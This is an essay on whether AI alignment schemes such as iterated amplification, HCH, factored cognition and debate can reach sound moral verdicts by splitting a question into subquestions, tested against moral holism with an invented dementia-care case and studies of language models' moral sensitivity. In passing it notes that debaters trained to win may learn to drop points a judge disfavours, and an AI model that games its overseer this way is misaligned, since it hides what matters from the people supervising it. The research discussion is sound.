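# Can Moral Judgment Be Split into Subquestions? Amplification, Factored Cognition and Moral Holism

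## What do amplification schemes do with a moral question, and what is the objection?

Amplification makes a deliberator more capable by letting it put subquestions to many copies of itself, or to assistants, and use their answers. AI safety researchers developed it from about 2016 onwards to train AI systems on questions too large for any one person to answer or check. Someone splits the question, other deliberators answer the pieces, each with little time and little text to read, and someone combines the answers. The designers meant questions of value to go through the same process as questions of fact. But some moral philosophers (holists, for short) think a moral verdict comes from weighing a whole case at once, and they expect people who judge the parts separately to get the verdict wrong.

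In an invented case, Mara promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia. Mara has lost her job because of caring for him, and her ten-year-old son is missing school. Her brother insists that she keep her word. Mara's account runs to several pages, and most of it is irrelevant, such as the details about the stair rail, her father's years as a surveyor, the bus that passes the nearest home, and an old quarrel about a piano. But in the middle she mentions one relevant fact, that her father was calmer during a week's respite stay in a care home, which gave the family a break. The question is whether Mara may move him into a home.

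### From one question to a tree

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the standard description of the method. A human expert, H, receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of X, the AI model in training, answers the subquestion. H reads each answer before asking the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. H and the copies of X together are called the amplified system. X is then trained on the system's questions and answers until it can quickly predict the system's answers on its own, a step called distillation. H then repeats the process with copies of the improved X.

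At first X answers at random, so H in effect works alone, and X learns to copy H's answers to easy questions. With X answering those, H can manage slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer, and so on. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers, with no score supplied from outside. Christiano and colleagues say that combining them usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

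Their worked example is a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, and each of these questions splits further. A node is one deliberator in the resulting tree, who sees only its own question, any context that came with it, and the answers it gets back. The root is the node that receives the original question. H needs value judgments at the root to decide how to compare benefits and which risks are acceptable. A value judgment is also a separate subquestion far down the tree, where the question about cost leads to the trade-off between costs now and costs later, and some node has to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences".

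Mara's question could go the same way. A root in a hurry might write these five subquestions.

| | Subquestion | Context the root sends with it |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | How binding is the promise, now that her father has dementia? | The promise and the diagnosis |
| f2 | Where would her father fare better? | His condition, and the respite stay if the root noticed it |
| f3 | What is the caring costing Mara? | The lost job |
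| f4 | What is her son losing, and what does she owe him? | His age and the missed school |
| f5 | How much should her brother's insistence count? | What he has said |

Each of the five nodes answers its question, perhaps after splitting it further. For example, the node with f2 might ask what can be inferred from one calm week about a permanent move. The root reads the five answers and says whether Mara may move her father.

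Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarizes the scheme and compares it with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a slow search improves on a neural network's first guess at a move and the network then trains to predict the search's result. Cotra lists three conditions for success: distillation must preserve what the human overseer values, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to raise their own ability without limit, given enough assistants, memory and time. The objection specific to holists concerns amplification, meaning what H and the assistants can do together before any model imitates them.

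Distillation does little to answer the complaint, because X is trained to match the team's answers. X does not have to copy the team's steps, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn shortcuts that treat a problem holistically. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But if the team gets Mara's question wrong, X will learn the wrong answer, even if it reaches that answer holistically.

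### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

As the loop is repeated with perfect imitation each time, the result approaches HCH, an ideal that Christiano (2016) defined in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In HCH, a human can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as she would if she also had the machine. She is therefore consulting a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, without end. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as the best available way to define precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited help from people who think as she does.

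He called HCH "a pretty problematic model" and kept it because he had no better one. Versions that could be built replace perfect imitation with a prediction of what the human would say, and he did not know whether these would be as capable as the predictor inside them, or whether they would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A human who refuses to rely on answers she cannot vouch for gets a weaker system, but one more likely to reflect her judgment. His hope also depended on the human being suitably prudent and wise, which is a lot to assume for a moral question. In Mara's tree all the nodes would be copies of one person, so a blind spot about promises or about old people would be in every node, and adding copies would not average it out.

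Whether these schemes can work depends on how far thinking can be split into smaller tasks. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit Ought, which studied this question, describes a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who have fifteen minutes each. If every copy also gets 100 copies, there are 10,000 of them two levels down. At ordinary human speed, the tree would use about 2,500 hours of work on one question, which is why distillation is needed.

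Ought (2018), a talk by the organization's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller, adds the working details. Each person gets a workspace with a question, a scratchpad, a way to ask subquestions and a budget to divide among them. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and with a limit of, say, fifteen minutes per person, no one builds up a private understanding that isn't in the record. Users can pass along pointers to large objects, so they can ask about a whole novel without copying it into the question. Mara's pages could be passed down the tree this way, but someone would still need time to read them.

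The term "factored cognition" refers both to this way of solving problems and to the hypothesis that it can solve hard ones. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that HCH gives the right answer to every question. Ought first asked a more modest question, whether many short, isolated contributions can recover what one person working over time can do, for essentially all important tasks, and then asked whether they could do better. Stuhlmüller treated both questions as open and identified problems likely to be hard to solve this way. One was an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves with concepts built up over the earlier chapters. Another was checking whether a politician's claim is true, where people seem to update "opaque internal models" and rely on heuristics they have trouble putting into words. Moral judgment, as holists describe it, has both difficulties.

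He also pointed out that the workspace system can run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, the reason is that people working in short, separate stints could not come up with the right procedure, not that the system could not run it. So a holist needs to argue that people working this way would not find the parts of a moral judgment, rather than that moral judgment is "not computable by parts."

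Designers can choose how strictly to isolate the nodes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes variants in which a node keeps a pointer to an assistant and sends follow-up messages. The root could then tell the node with the promise question, a few minutes later, that the father had been calmer in respite care. The holist objection is easiest to make against the version without follow-up messages. Designers can allow them, but the process then takes longer and each step is harder to inspect.

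Debate is another scheme, in which two AI systems defend rival answers to a question in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the weak point in the other's case. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021) that debate and amplification are closely related. Christiano and Amodei wrote that both aim at tasks people cannot perform or judge directly, and that both let people supervise indirectly, in rounds. In amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from a debater with a position to defend. A debate also follows a single path down the tree of subquestions, because the opponent picks one claim to dispute, and the judge may end up ruling on something quite small. A debate about Mara could finish with the judge deciding whether one calm week is good evidence. The opponent may also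 attack the claim that all the considerations together permit the move, and the other side then has to break that claim into smaller ones, which a holist doubts anyone can do.

### The step that stays whole

Amplification still relies on whole judgments. Harth points out in *Intuition*, one of a series of essays on factored cognition, that debate and HCH both contain a step that by definition cannot be decomposed and that happens entirely inside a human head. In debate, this step is the judge's ruling on the last statement. In HCH, it is a node answering its own question once it has the answers from the nodes below it.

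The final judgment is left to the root by definition. Suppose the root finds the five answers about Mara hard to weigh and asks a copy, "How should I weigh these?" The root then has six answers and still has to reply to its original question. It can keep asking until its budget runs out, but at the end a person has to read some text and draw a conclusion. The most the root can do is make that last step easier, by gathering text from which a sensible person would draw the right conclusion.

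Both sides can use this. A defender can say that the scheme requires the same weighing that Mara's friends would do, only with better information. The holist can reply that her friends would weigh her life itself, rather than the five short reports about it that the root receives.

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to state. Write V for the verdict and

V = g(f1, ..., fn)

where each f is the answer to one subquestion and g is the recombination, whatever the node does to get from those answers to its own. The pattern repeats lower down: f2 is itself some g applied to the answers that its node received, until a node answers without help. Let x be the whole case and x1, ..., xn the portions of it that the nodes see. Then the tree delivers g(f1(x1), ..., fn(xn)). Let J(x) be the verdict of a wise person who has taken in all of x. The holist's claim is that for many moral questions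 no choice of g and of the f's, within the budget, gets from the portions to J(x).

Without the words "within the budget", the claim would be false, because the root could send all of x to a single node, let that node judge the whole case, and repeat its answer. This would fit the formula without dividing the question. Mara's few pages would fit into one person's fifteen minutes, so her case is good for testing the tree against a single careful reader, but it doesn't need a tree. The scheme's designers care about questions whose x is far too long for any one person, such as what a whole country's policy on dementia care should be.

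### Four needs and an argument

For the tree to give the right verdict, four things have to go right.

1. Someone picks the right subquestions.
2. Nodes can answer each subquestion apart from the others.
3. The skill and the context that a subquestion calls for reach the node that has it.
4. A node can recombine the answers into a verdict on the original question.

Picking subquestions is hard because the person who splits the question may not have read the case. Christiano and colleagues count on H being able to split a question without reading everything. They write that answering requires understanding the entire context but perhaps splitting does not, so H can look at small parts as needed. This seems only partly right in Mara's case. Anyone could write the five subquestions in the table after reading her first paragraph, because people ask them about any parent with dementia. None of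 them mentions the respite stay, which will reach the f2 node only if somebody finds the line about it and thinks it worth passing on.

When subquestions are answered separately, the f1 node evaluates how binding the promise is without any information about the son or the calm week. It may return "very", but the answer might have been different if the node had been given the rest of the case.

Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* is an early statement of the worry about context. In his example, an assistant has to drive a good person to an important meeting, and there is a pigeon on the road. Whether the assistant may run it over depends on whether it is a common pigeon in a city with too many of them or the last male of its species. Armstrong argues that an assistant cannot tell that its task is benign without knowing the full context, the trade-offs and the risks. But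 sending the full context to every assistant defeats the purpose of the scheme, which was that only the top of the tree should have to keep the overall picture in mind. A commenter who had been working with Ought hoped that in a large network of tasks the moral problems "could be isolated to very specific questions", which people could then test with special care. If Armstrong is right, the moral problems can't be isolated, because any task may unexpectedly raise one. However, his argument assumes that the assistant must have either the full context or a complete list of trade-offs in advance, and an assistant that can stop and ask needs less than that.

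Skill is a separate worry from context. Harth quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah on the mathematician Ramanujan, who would see the answer to a very hard problem at once but could say little about how he got it. Shah offered this as a hard case for factored cognition, and some holists think people with good moral judgment reach their answers the same way. If the human at the root of HCH lacks this skill, every copy lacks it too.

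Harth shows that recombination is left undivided. The root must be able to do it in a single step, with limited resources, using reports.

The holist objection is that these needs are not met in moral cases. Here is the argument, with its first four premises in the same order as the needs.

1. Which features of a case matter morally becomes clear only to someone who has grasped the whole case, so a node that splits the question beforehand will miss some of them.
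2. How much a consideration counts, and sometimes whether it counts for or against, depends on what else is true of the case, so a node that sees it alone cannot tell.
3. Judging well takes a trained eye and some closeness to the people concerned, and a short written question conveys neither.
4. Getting from partial answers to a verdict is itself a judgment on the whole case, and partial answers are too thin a basis for it.
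5. A failure on any of these points makes the tree's verdict wrong, or else right only by luck, or because one node has in effect judged the whole case.
6. Therefore amplification does not reliably give the right verdict on moral questions.

Given premise 5, an objector needs only one of the first four premises, whereas a defender has to answer all four. For example, someone who denies that reasons change their force from case to case might still think that moral perception cannot be put into words, and that would be enough for the objection.

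Premise 5 needs the most repair. Errors in a sub-answer often make no difference. If the f3 node somewhat overstates the burden of caring on Mara, the answer to "May she move him?" will usually stay the same. Christiano and colleagues also require only that a round of amplification help at all, even inefficiently. If a team of ten does 10% better than one agent alone, that agent still has something to learn from. A tree with some faults might well do better than one person deciding about Mara in fifteen minutes without help. So the objector should say that the faults are systematic. If trees keep losing the same kind of detail, such as the odd line on page three that changes how everything else looks, then each round of distillation trains the next model on verdicts that lack it, and more rounds will not bring it back. That version of premise 5 is plausible, but it is an empirical claim,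 and the 2018 experiments do not help settle it because they used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-coded program in place of H.

The conclusion is also too broad. Whether Mara may read her father's post to pay his bills is a moral question, but splitting it into subquestions would probably still give the right answer. The cases that matter to the objection are those in which serious considerations conflict.

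### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that moral judgment "cannot be broken into parts" may mean that the work cannot be divided, so that no team of deliberators who each see a portion of the case can do what one person who sees all of it can do. In the notation, this means that nodes on a budget cannot compute the f's and g. Or they may mean only that the verdict is not a simple function of partial verdicts, so that nobody could find it by scoring each consideration and adding up the scores. In that case, g is not addition or anything nearly as simple.

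Neither implies the other. Whether two people live at the same address is not a sum of facts about each of them, but the work still divides perfectly. One clerk can look up the first address, another can look up the second, and a third can compare them, so g is a test for equality. Conversely, suppose the merit of a twelve-chapter novel were exactly the sum of what its chapters contribute, so that g is addition. Twelve readers with one chapter each still could not work out the novel's merit, because nobody can tell what chapter nine contributes without having read the other eleven.

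Amplification allows g to be complicated. Suppose the promise to Mara's father was really a promise to spare him misery, and so loses much of its force if he is happier in care. Then no fixed score can represent the promise's weight, and adding up scores gives the wrong verdict. But a root that receives "binding, unless he would be better off there" from one node and "calmer during the respite week" from another can combine the two answers. Evidence that people do not simply add up moral considerations therefore counts against additive rules for g, but it needs a further premise to count against amplification.

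The further premise would be that the considerations interact in too many ways for the sub-answers to cover. With five considerations, each either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations of the other four for the node that judges the promise. With twenty there are 524,288, too many for anyone to write a conditional answer for each. In the worst case, the node must be given the actual combination, which amounts to being given the rest of the case. Most real cases are surely milder, with only two or three of many conditions making a difference to the promise. The f1 node would do well enough if it mentioned those two or three, but it would have to identify them without having read about the week when Mara's father was calm.

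## Who decides which considerations become subquestions?

The root decides, often before it has read much of the case. Suppose Mara's root reads only her first paragraph, writes the five subquestions, and sends f2 (where would her father fare better?) with only his diagnosis. The f2 node answers that people with dementia often find a move upsetting, so he will probably do better at home unless there is evidence to the contrary. The f1 node answers that the promise binds Mara unless her father would be better off in a home. The other nodes report that caring for him has been very hard on Mara, that her son is falling behind, and that her brother's insistence adds little. The root concludes that she should keep her promise and look for more help at home.

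All five answers are sensible given the information the nodes had, and better answers would not have helped. A dementia specialist at f2 could have said more precisely how often such moves go badly, but the root would have given the same verdict with more confidence.

Correct answers lower in the tree can't repair the omission. Imagine a second family exactly like Mara's, except that the father was frightened and sleepless during his respite week. If no node receives the line about the week, then the portions x1, ..., xn are the same for both families, and the tree must return the same V. A wise person who had read both accounts might well tell the two daughters different things. If so, the tree returns the wrong answer for one family, whatever f's and g it uses.

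A further question could repair this omission. An f2 node with a pointer to Mara's pages might naturally ask whether her father has ever stayed anywhere else, and another node could look. But no node is in a position to ask about some other omissions. None of the five subquestions concerns what her father wants now, or whether the brother who is keen on the promise could do some of the caring.

### Does noticing follow rules?

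A feature of a situation is morally salient when it stands out as morally relevant. Several philosophers think that much of moral skill lies in noticing such features, before any deliberation starts. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a mother who behaves well to her son's wife but thinks her common and noisy. The mother suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and looks again until she sees the younger woman as fresh and spontaneous. Murdoch calls this patient looking "attention", and counts it as moral activity even though the mother's outward behaviour never changes. *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, which builds on Murdoch, describes moral perception as an imaginative exploration of particular people, situations and events. On this view, the mother could not have written down beforehand what she was looking for, so she could not have handed the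 search to someone else as a subquestion.

Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), distinguishes perception from judgment, which he understands as connecting moral rules with particular situations. Someone may reason well, test her principles impartially and deliberate skilfully, but this may be useless if she doesn't see that she faces a moral situation, or misreads its character. Blum thinks one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they see the moral features of situations. If he is right, skilled deliberation at every node would not make up for a failure to see those features at the root.

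Barbara Herman's account gives a designer much more to build with than either of these. Herman is a Kantian, and in Kant's ethics a person tests the principle of a proposed act by asking whether everyone could act on it. To state the principle, the person first has to know which features of the act belong in it. Herman says people know this because they have learned "rules of moral salience", which mark such things as lying, stealing, helping and keeping promises as morally relevant. The rules derive from Kant's demand to treat people always as ends, and they identify what a person has to take into account without settling what to do. If people notice moral considerations this way, a designer could give the root a list of the rules and have it generate one subquestion for each rule that applies.

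Tsu (2020) argues in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that it is not. A person can learn only finitely many rules, but almost any feature can matter in the right setting. Yellow shoelaces matter if you promised your girlfriend you would wear them on a date, and the fact that today is Tuesday matters if that is the day of the funeral of a friend who died saving your life. Herman could reply that the rule about promises covers the shoelaces, because anyone who takes promises seriously will be alert to what she promised. Tsu answers that a man can be serious about his promise and still overlook his laces after a long day at work. The rules also have exceptions, which Herman accepts, since rules simple enough to guide people cannot list them all. For example, the pain of a blood test is hardly a moral issue, and neither is a lie in a game of bluffing. Tsu prefers John McDowell's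 view that people see what matters through a sensitivity that no rule in non-moral terms captures, and he groups Murdoch and Blum with McDowell.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend rules by arguing that wise people are finite, so if they reliably spot what matters, the number of things that can matter must be small enough to write down. Tsu replies that a wise person only has to respond to the few relevant features present on a given occasion, much as an art critic can judge a painting without a list of everything that could improve one.

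These arguments weaken the idea that noticing is entirely a matter of rules, but a root node doesn't need that idea to be true. A list that raised most of the right questions most of the time would help. The man with the shoelaces knows the rule but is too tired to apply it, and a fresh node whose only task was to check what he promised would not have that problem. The respite stay isn't a hard case for Herman either. Any list would include the father's welfare, and the calm week is plainly evidence about it, so the only difficulty is that somebody has to read page three.

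The philosopher Andy Clark gives another reason for wanting rules. He argues that people who solve a moral problem together need explicit principles as a starting point for discussion, and this applies directly to trees. Tsu objects that they can exchange stories instead, as religious teachers have done. But stories take time to tell and hear, and each node is limited to fifteen minutes.

### Tidy and untidy cases

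Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether language models can notice what matters. They objected that earlier tests used prepackaged cases, in which a writer had already removed the clutter and described what was left with words such as "steal" and "lie". In their own study, each respondent read a short case and did five things:

1. listed its morally relevant features
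2. divided 100 points of importance among them
3. said why each one mattered
4. combined these reasons into an overall judgment
5. said what further information might be relevant

The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, three from each of four collections. Six models responded to them: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Twenty-two members of the public also responded, and the researchers chose the best human response to each vignette. Then 590 assessors compared responses in pairs and said which was better on each of the five tasks. Four models beat the human responses at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a coefficient of 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means that assessors would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task.

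For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 30 unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language and bury the relevant features among irrelevant ones. An independent expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12. This time, professional philosophers also responded, and a new group of 586 assessors made the comparisons.

The results reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now did worse than the public at identifying relevant features (−0.35, so assessors would prefer its response about 41% of the time), as did Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from the public on this task. Claude and Gemini were also worse at dividing up the points, but no model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks, which is consistent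 with Blum's view that noticing is a different skill from deliberating.

A holist would predict roughly this for Mara's tree, where the reasoning is sound and the problem is what it starts from. But the two experiments used different stories, and most of the assessors were North American in the first and British in the second, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the clutter. Using tidy and untidy versions of the same 12 stories would have made a better comparison. The assessors could also credit only features they themselves recognized as relevant.

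Those six models are now old. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The eight were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers wanted to use 1,000 cases, and human assessors would have been slow and expensive for that many. The usual substitute is to have another model judge the answers, but that is circular because the judge would need the ability being tested, which is finding the relevant features of an untidy case.

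So the researchers tested for invariance. A model that can tell what matters should list the same features when irrelevant material is added. They added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details in the case itself, or a stranger's chat history, then used a fixed program to score how close in meaning the lists from before and after were, with 1 as the closest possible match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The number of features a model listed often changed, but their content seemed to stay much the same.

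The researchers warn that a model which gave the same generic list for every case would pass. There are two more reasons for caution if the worry is about something like the respite stay. First, the score is an average over all the features on a list. Suppose a model lists ten features for the tidy case and loses one of them in the untidy version. If nine still match at 0.85 and the tenth finds only a 0.6 match, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.825, and nobody would notice. Second, the researchers selected cases rich in moral vocabulary, whereas the 2025 study had removed such words, and Mara's line about a calm week contains none. So the newer models are probably better at ignoring distractions, but it remains unclear how well they recognize the importance of a plain fact.

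Stable lists would not guarantee stable verdicts either. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three dilemmas, each in five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant feature and every number the same. In one dilemma, an agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a leak and has instructions to wait for legal review. The rate at which a model chose a given action varied by up to 99 percentage points between paraphrases, and for eight of the nine models it varied by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were in both 2026 studies, with largest swings of 97, 86 and 55 points. The study used only three scripted dilemmas, chosen so that either option was defensible. Still, every subquestion written at the root of a tree paraphrases the case, so its wording may matter as well as its topic.

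A third way to measure noticing is to have experts list in advance what a good response should mention. In *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and more than a third of them were about identifying relevant considerations. The researchers graded 14 models from 2025 on the reasoning they produced before answering. On average, the models met 52.7% of the criteria about identifying considerations, ranging from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

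The low scores are partly due to how the researchers measured them. Models whose weights are not public, such as GPT-5, tend to show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit parts of it. Longer reasoning also has more chances to satisfy a criterion. A model did the grading here too, but this is less circular because experts had already identified what to look for. The judge only had to check whether the text mentioned the patients, which is far easier than thinking of them.

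### Catching what the root left out

None of these studies gave its cases to a tree, so the remedies below rest on argument and some indirect evidence.

The simplest remedy is to add a node whose question is "What has been missed?" Given only the five subquestions, this node would probably return questions about what Mara's father wants now and whether her brother could help, because people ask these things about any family in this position. A checklist would make the node more reliable, and even particularists can accept one. According to Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, allows that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have.

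The node can't find the respite stay in a list of questions, but it might ask whether there has ever been a trial stay. A little evidence suggests that asking for missing information is easier than noticing which features are relevant. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the worst at identifying relevant features but better than the public at saying what further information would help.

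If the node can also read Mara's pages, it should find the calm week. For a case too long for one reader, the root could give each page to a different node, along with the original question, and ask each to report anything that bears on it. Whoever gets page 3 would report the respite stay. But these readers would miss Tsu's shoelaces. If the promise is on page 2 and the brown laces are on page 40, the reader of page 40 has no reason to mention them. A second round, in which every reader has a list of what the first round found, would fix this if someone had reported the promise. It would still miss two details that look trivial separately but matter together. Nodes could catch those by reading every pair of pages, but a 300-page file has 44,850 pairs.

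The opposite problem is that a deliberator asked what has been missed will nearly always find something, so the root may get back the stair rail and the piano along with the calm week. It then has to judge which of them matter. Choosing from a list is presumably easier than drawing one up, but it still takes some of the skill that the root was short of.

Another remedy is to have several roots split the question independently and to pool their subquestions. If each root misses a given consideration 47% of the time, which is about the average miss rate on *MoReBench*, and the misses are independent, then five roots will all miss it only about 2% of the time. The trouble is that in HCH the roots are copies of one person. Let s be the share of relevant considerations that no copy would ever think of, and let m be the chance that a single copy misses any one of the others. Then the share that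 k roots still miss between them is

s + (1 − s)mᵏ

More roots shrink the second term but do not change s. If s is 20%, five hundred roots will still miss a fifth of what matters. Nobody has measured s, but when Kilov and colleagues drew five responses from each model, the responses were so similar that they kept only the first. Using roots from different model families might lower s, but the large gaps between families on *MoReBench* show only that some miss more than others, and they may all miss the same things.

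Pooling works best on omissions due to chance, such as leaving out the respite stay. Designers can help by starting each root on a different page of Mara's account, so that at least one root reads the middle while it is still choosing subquestions.

The remaining remedy is an opponent with a reason to look for omissions, as in debate. Whoever argues that Mara may move her father has a strong incentive to read all her pages, and the calm week is the best evidence in them. An opponent is therefore good at finding facts that favour one of the two answers, but less useful for finding considerations that favour neither. If one side defends moving him and the other defends keeping him at home, neither gains by asking whether the brother could take him at weekends, though that might be best for everyone. An opponent may also bring up the piano quarrel because it stirs the judge's feelings, which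 is the kind of distraction that Kilov and colleagues added on purpose.

The judge's own blind spots limit this remedy as well. A debater trained to win raises the points that have won before. If the judge is a copy of the root and thinks that a man with dementia has no wishes worth consulting, an opponent that brings up the father's wishes will lose and, after enough training, stop bringing them up. The scheme can catch that omission only if someone who is not a copy of the root judges the debate or writes some of the subquestions.

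## Can a consideration be judged apart from the rest of the case?

Suppose Mara's root has found every relevant consideration, including the respite week. It still has to pass each one to a node that is given little else. The f1 node gets the promise and the diagnosis, and has to assess how binding the promise is. Many philosophers would reply that a promise has no fixed strength, because its strength depends on the rest of the case.

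In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. Philosophers call this view the holism of reasons. His first example is about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

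Dancy thinks reasons for action vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if you are protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Being considerate usually makes an act better, but not if you are wiping the brow of someone who is sweating from torturing somebody. Even a promise may not always give you a reason to keep it. W. D. Ross held that it does, and Dancy asks what Ross would say about a promise not to keep your next three promises.

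In these cases the reason disappears or reverses rather than being outweighed. If pressure from her father only gave Mara a competing reason, the f1 node's answer would still be correct, and the root could weigh the pressure against it later. But if the pressure weakens the promise's own force, an f1 answer that ignores the pressure is already wrong when it reaches the root.

### Reasons and their conditions

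If a feature is a reason in one case but not in another, some other difference between the cases must explain why. Dancy accepts this, and separates reasons from the conditions that affect them. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) illustrates these conditions with a funny remark. Its humor is a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, this may defeat the reason altogether. An audience that will appreciate the joke enables the reason, and a gloomy mood that needs breaking intensifies it. Other facts may weaken the reason without removing it. Mara's promise could be subject to conditions of all these kinds.

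| Role | What it does | Possible example in Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Counts for or against an act | She promised |
| Enabler | Has to be present for something else to be a reason | Keeping the promise would not itself be wrong |
| Disabler | Stops something else from being a reason | Her father lied to her to get the promise |
| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | He turned down a place in sheltered housing because he relied on it |
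| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | He refused an operation until she promised |

An enabler allows a reason to count but is not itself a further reason. If Mara's father had not pressed her at all, her promise would count fully, but the lack of pressure would not be another reason to keep him at home. So a root that received "she promised" from one node and "she promised freely" from another, and scored two points for keeping him at home, would be counting the promise twice. The distinction helps a designer because the root has to weigh reasons against each other, whereas a node can often deal with an enabler or disabler by checking whether it is present.

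### Does the part change, or does the whole add something?

An older version of the same problem concerns value. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. The usual example is pleasure at someone else's suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, Moore thought this pleasure was as good as any other, because a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. In his view, though, the pleasure and the suffering together form a whole bad enough to outweigh the pleasure. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to say that the part's value changes with the context, so that this pleasure is not good at all.

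Thomas Hurka separates these two readings of Moore's principle in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998). On the reading Moore intended, the parts keep their values and the whole may have an additional value. On the other reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts change in value when they enter the whole. Hurka calls Moore's reading "holistic", but Dancy's holism corresponds to the other reading, so "added value" and "changed parts" are less confusing names.

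Hurka also shows that the two readings can always agree on the total. Suppose a freely given promise would count 10 in favour of keeping Mara's father at home, and his refusal to have the operation reduces this to 2. On the changed-parts reading, the promise itself now counts 2. On the added-value reading, the promise still counts 10, and the combination of promise and pressure counts −8. Moore was writing about the value of states of affairs and Mara is asking what she may do, but the arithmetic is the same. People who disagree about the readings can therefore give her the same advice.

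However, a tree would go wrong in different places depending on which reading is right. If the changed-parts reading is right, an f1 node without information about the operation wrongly returns 10, and the root can't detect the error from the answer. Including that information in the node's input fixes this.

If the added-value reading is right, the f1 node correctly returns 10. Another node, which considers the pressure by itself, correctly returns 0, because being pressed is in itself no reason for or against a care home. The root adds these answers and gets 10 instead of 2. No node was asked about the promise and the pressure together, and giving the existing nodes more context would not change their answers. The root therefore needs either a subquestion about the pair or a better way of combining the answers it already has.

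The changed-parts reading also leaves open which part changes. When someone enjoys another person's pain, does the pleasure become bad, or does the pain become worse because somebody is enjoying it? A designer who relies on passing context to the right node has to decide, or else send the context to both. Asking about the pleasure and pain together avoids the choice. Campbell Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) sides with Moore, partly on the grounds that letting parts vary multiplies values needlessly. If values are constant, one answer in a tree about promises to parents could serve for many families, with separate answers for whatever is unusual about each. Dancy bases his own view on a link between values and reasons, and it does seem odd to call the sadist's pleasure good if nobody has any reason to want it to continue. But a designer could add up values Moore's way without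 accepting his account of value, since both views give the same totals.

### Adding and multiplying

A common method of argument in moral philosophy leads people to expect a consideration to have the same force everywhere. Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, criticized what he called contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in one factor to see whether the verdict changes. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains the criticism through James Rachels's argument about euthanasia. Rachels imagines two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does it, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, and so cannot matter in euthanasia either.

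Kagan objects that the conclusion follows only if moral factors add up, each contributing the same amount wherever it occurs. A factor may make no difference between two murderous cousins but a large difference between two doctors, because the other facts in each case affect what it contributes. Comparing the cousins therefore cannot show whether the factor matters in the doctors' case.

A node with a bare subquestion is likely to reason as Rachels did. To judge how strong Mara's promise is, it may imagine two daughters who are alike except that one of them promised, and ask how much more that daughter owes her father. The answer is about the imagined daughters, but the root then applies it to Mara. Dancy similarly objects to asking what a consideration would do if it were the only relevant one. He compares this to judging what a footballer contributed to his team's win by asking how the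 game would have gone with nobody else on the field.

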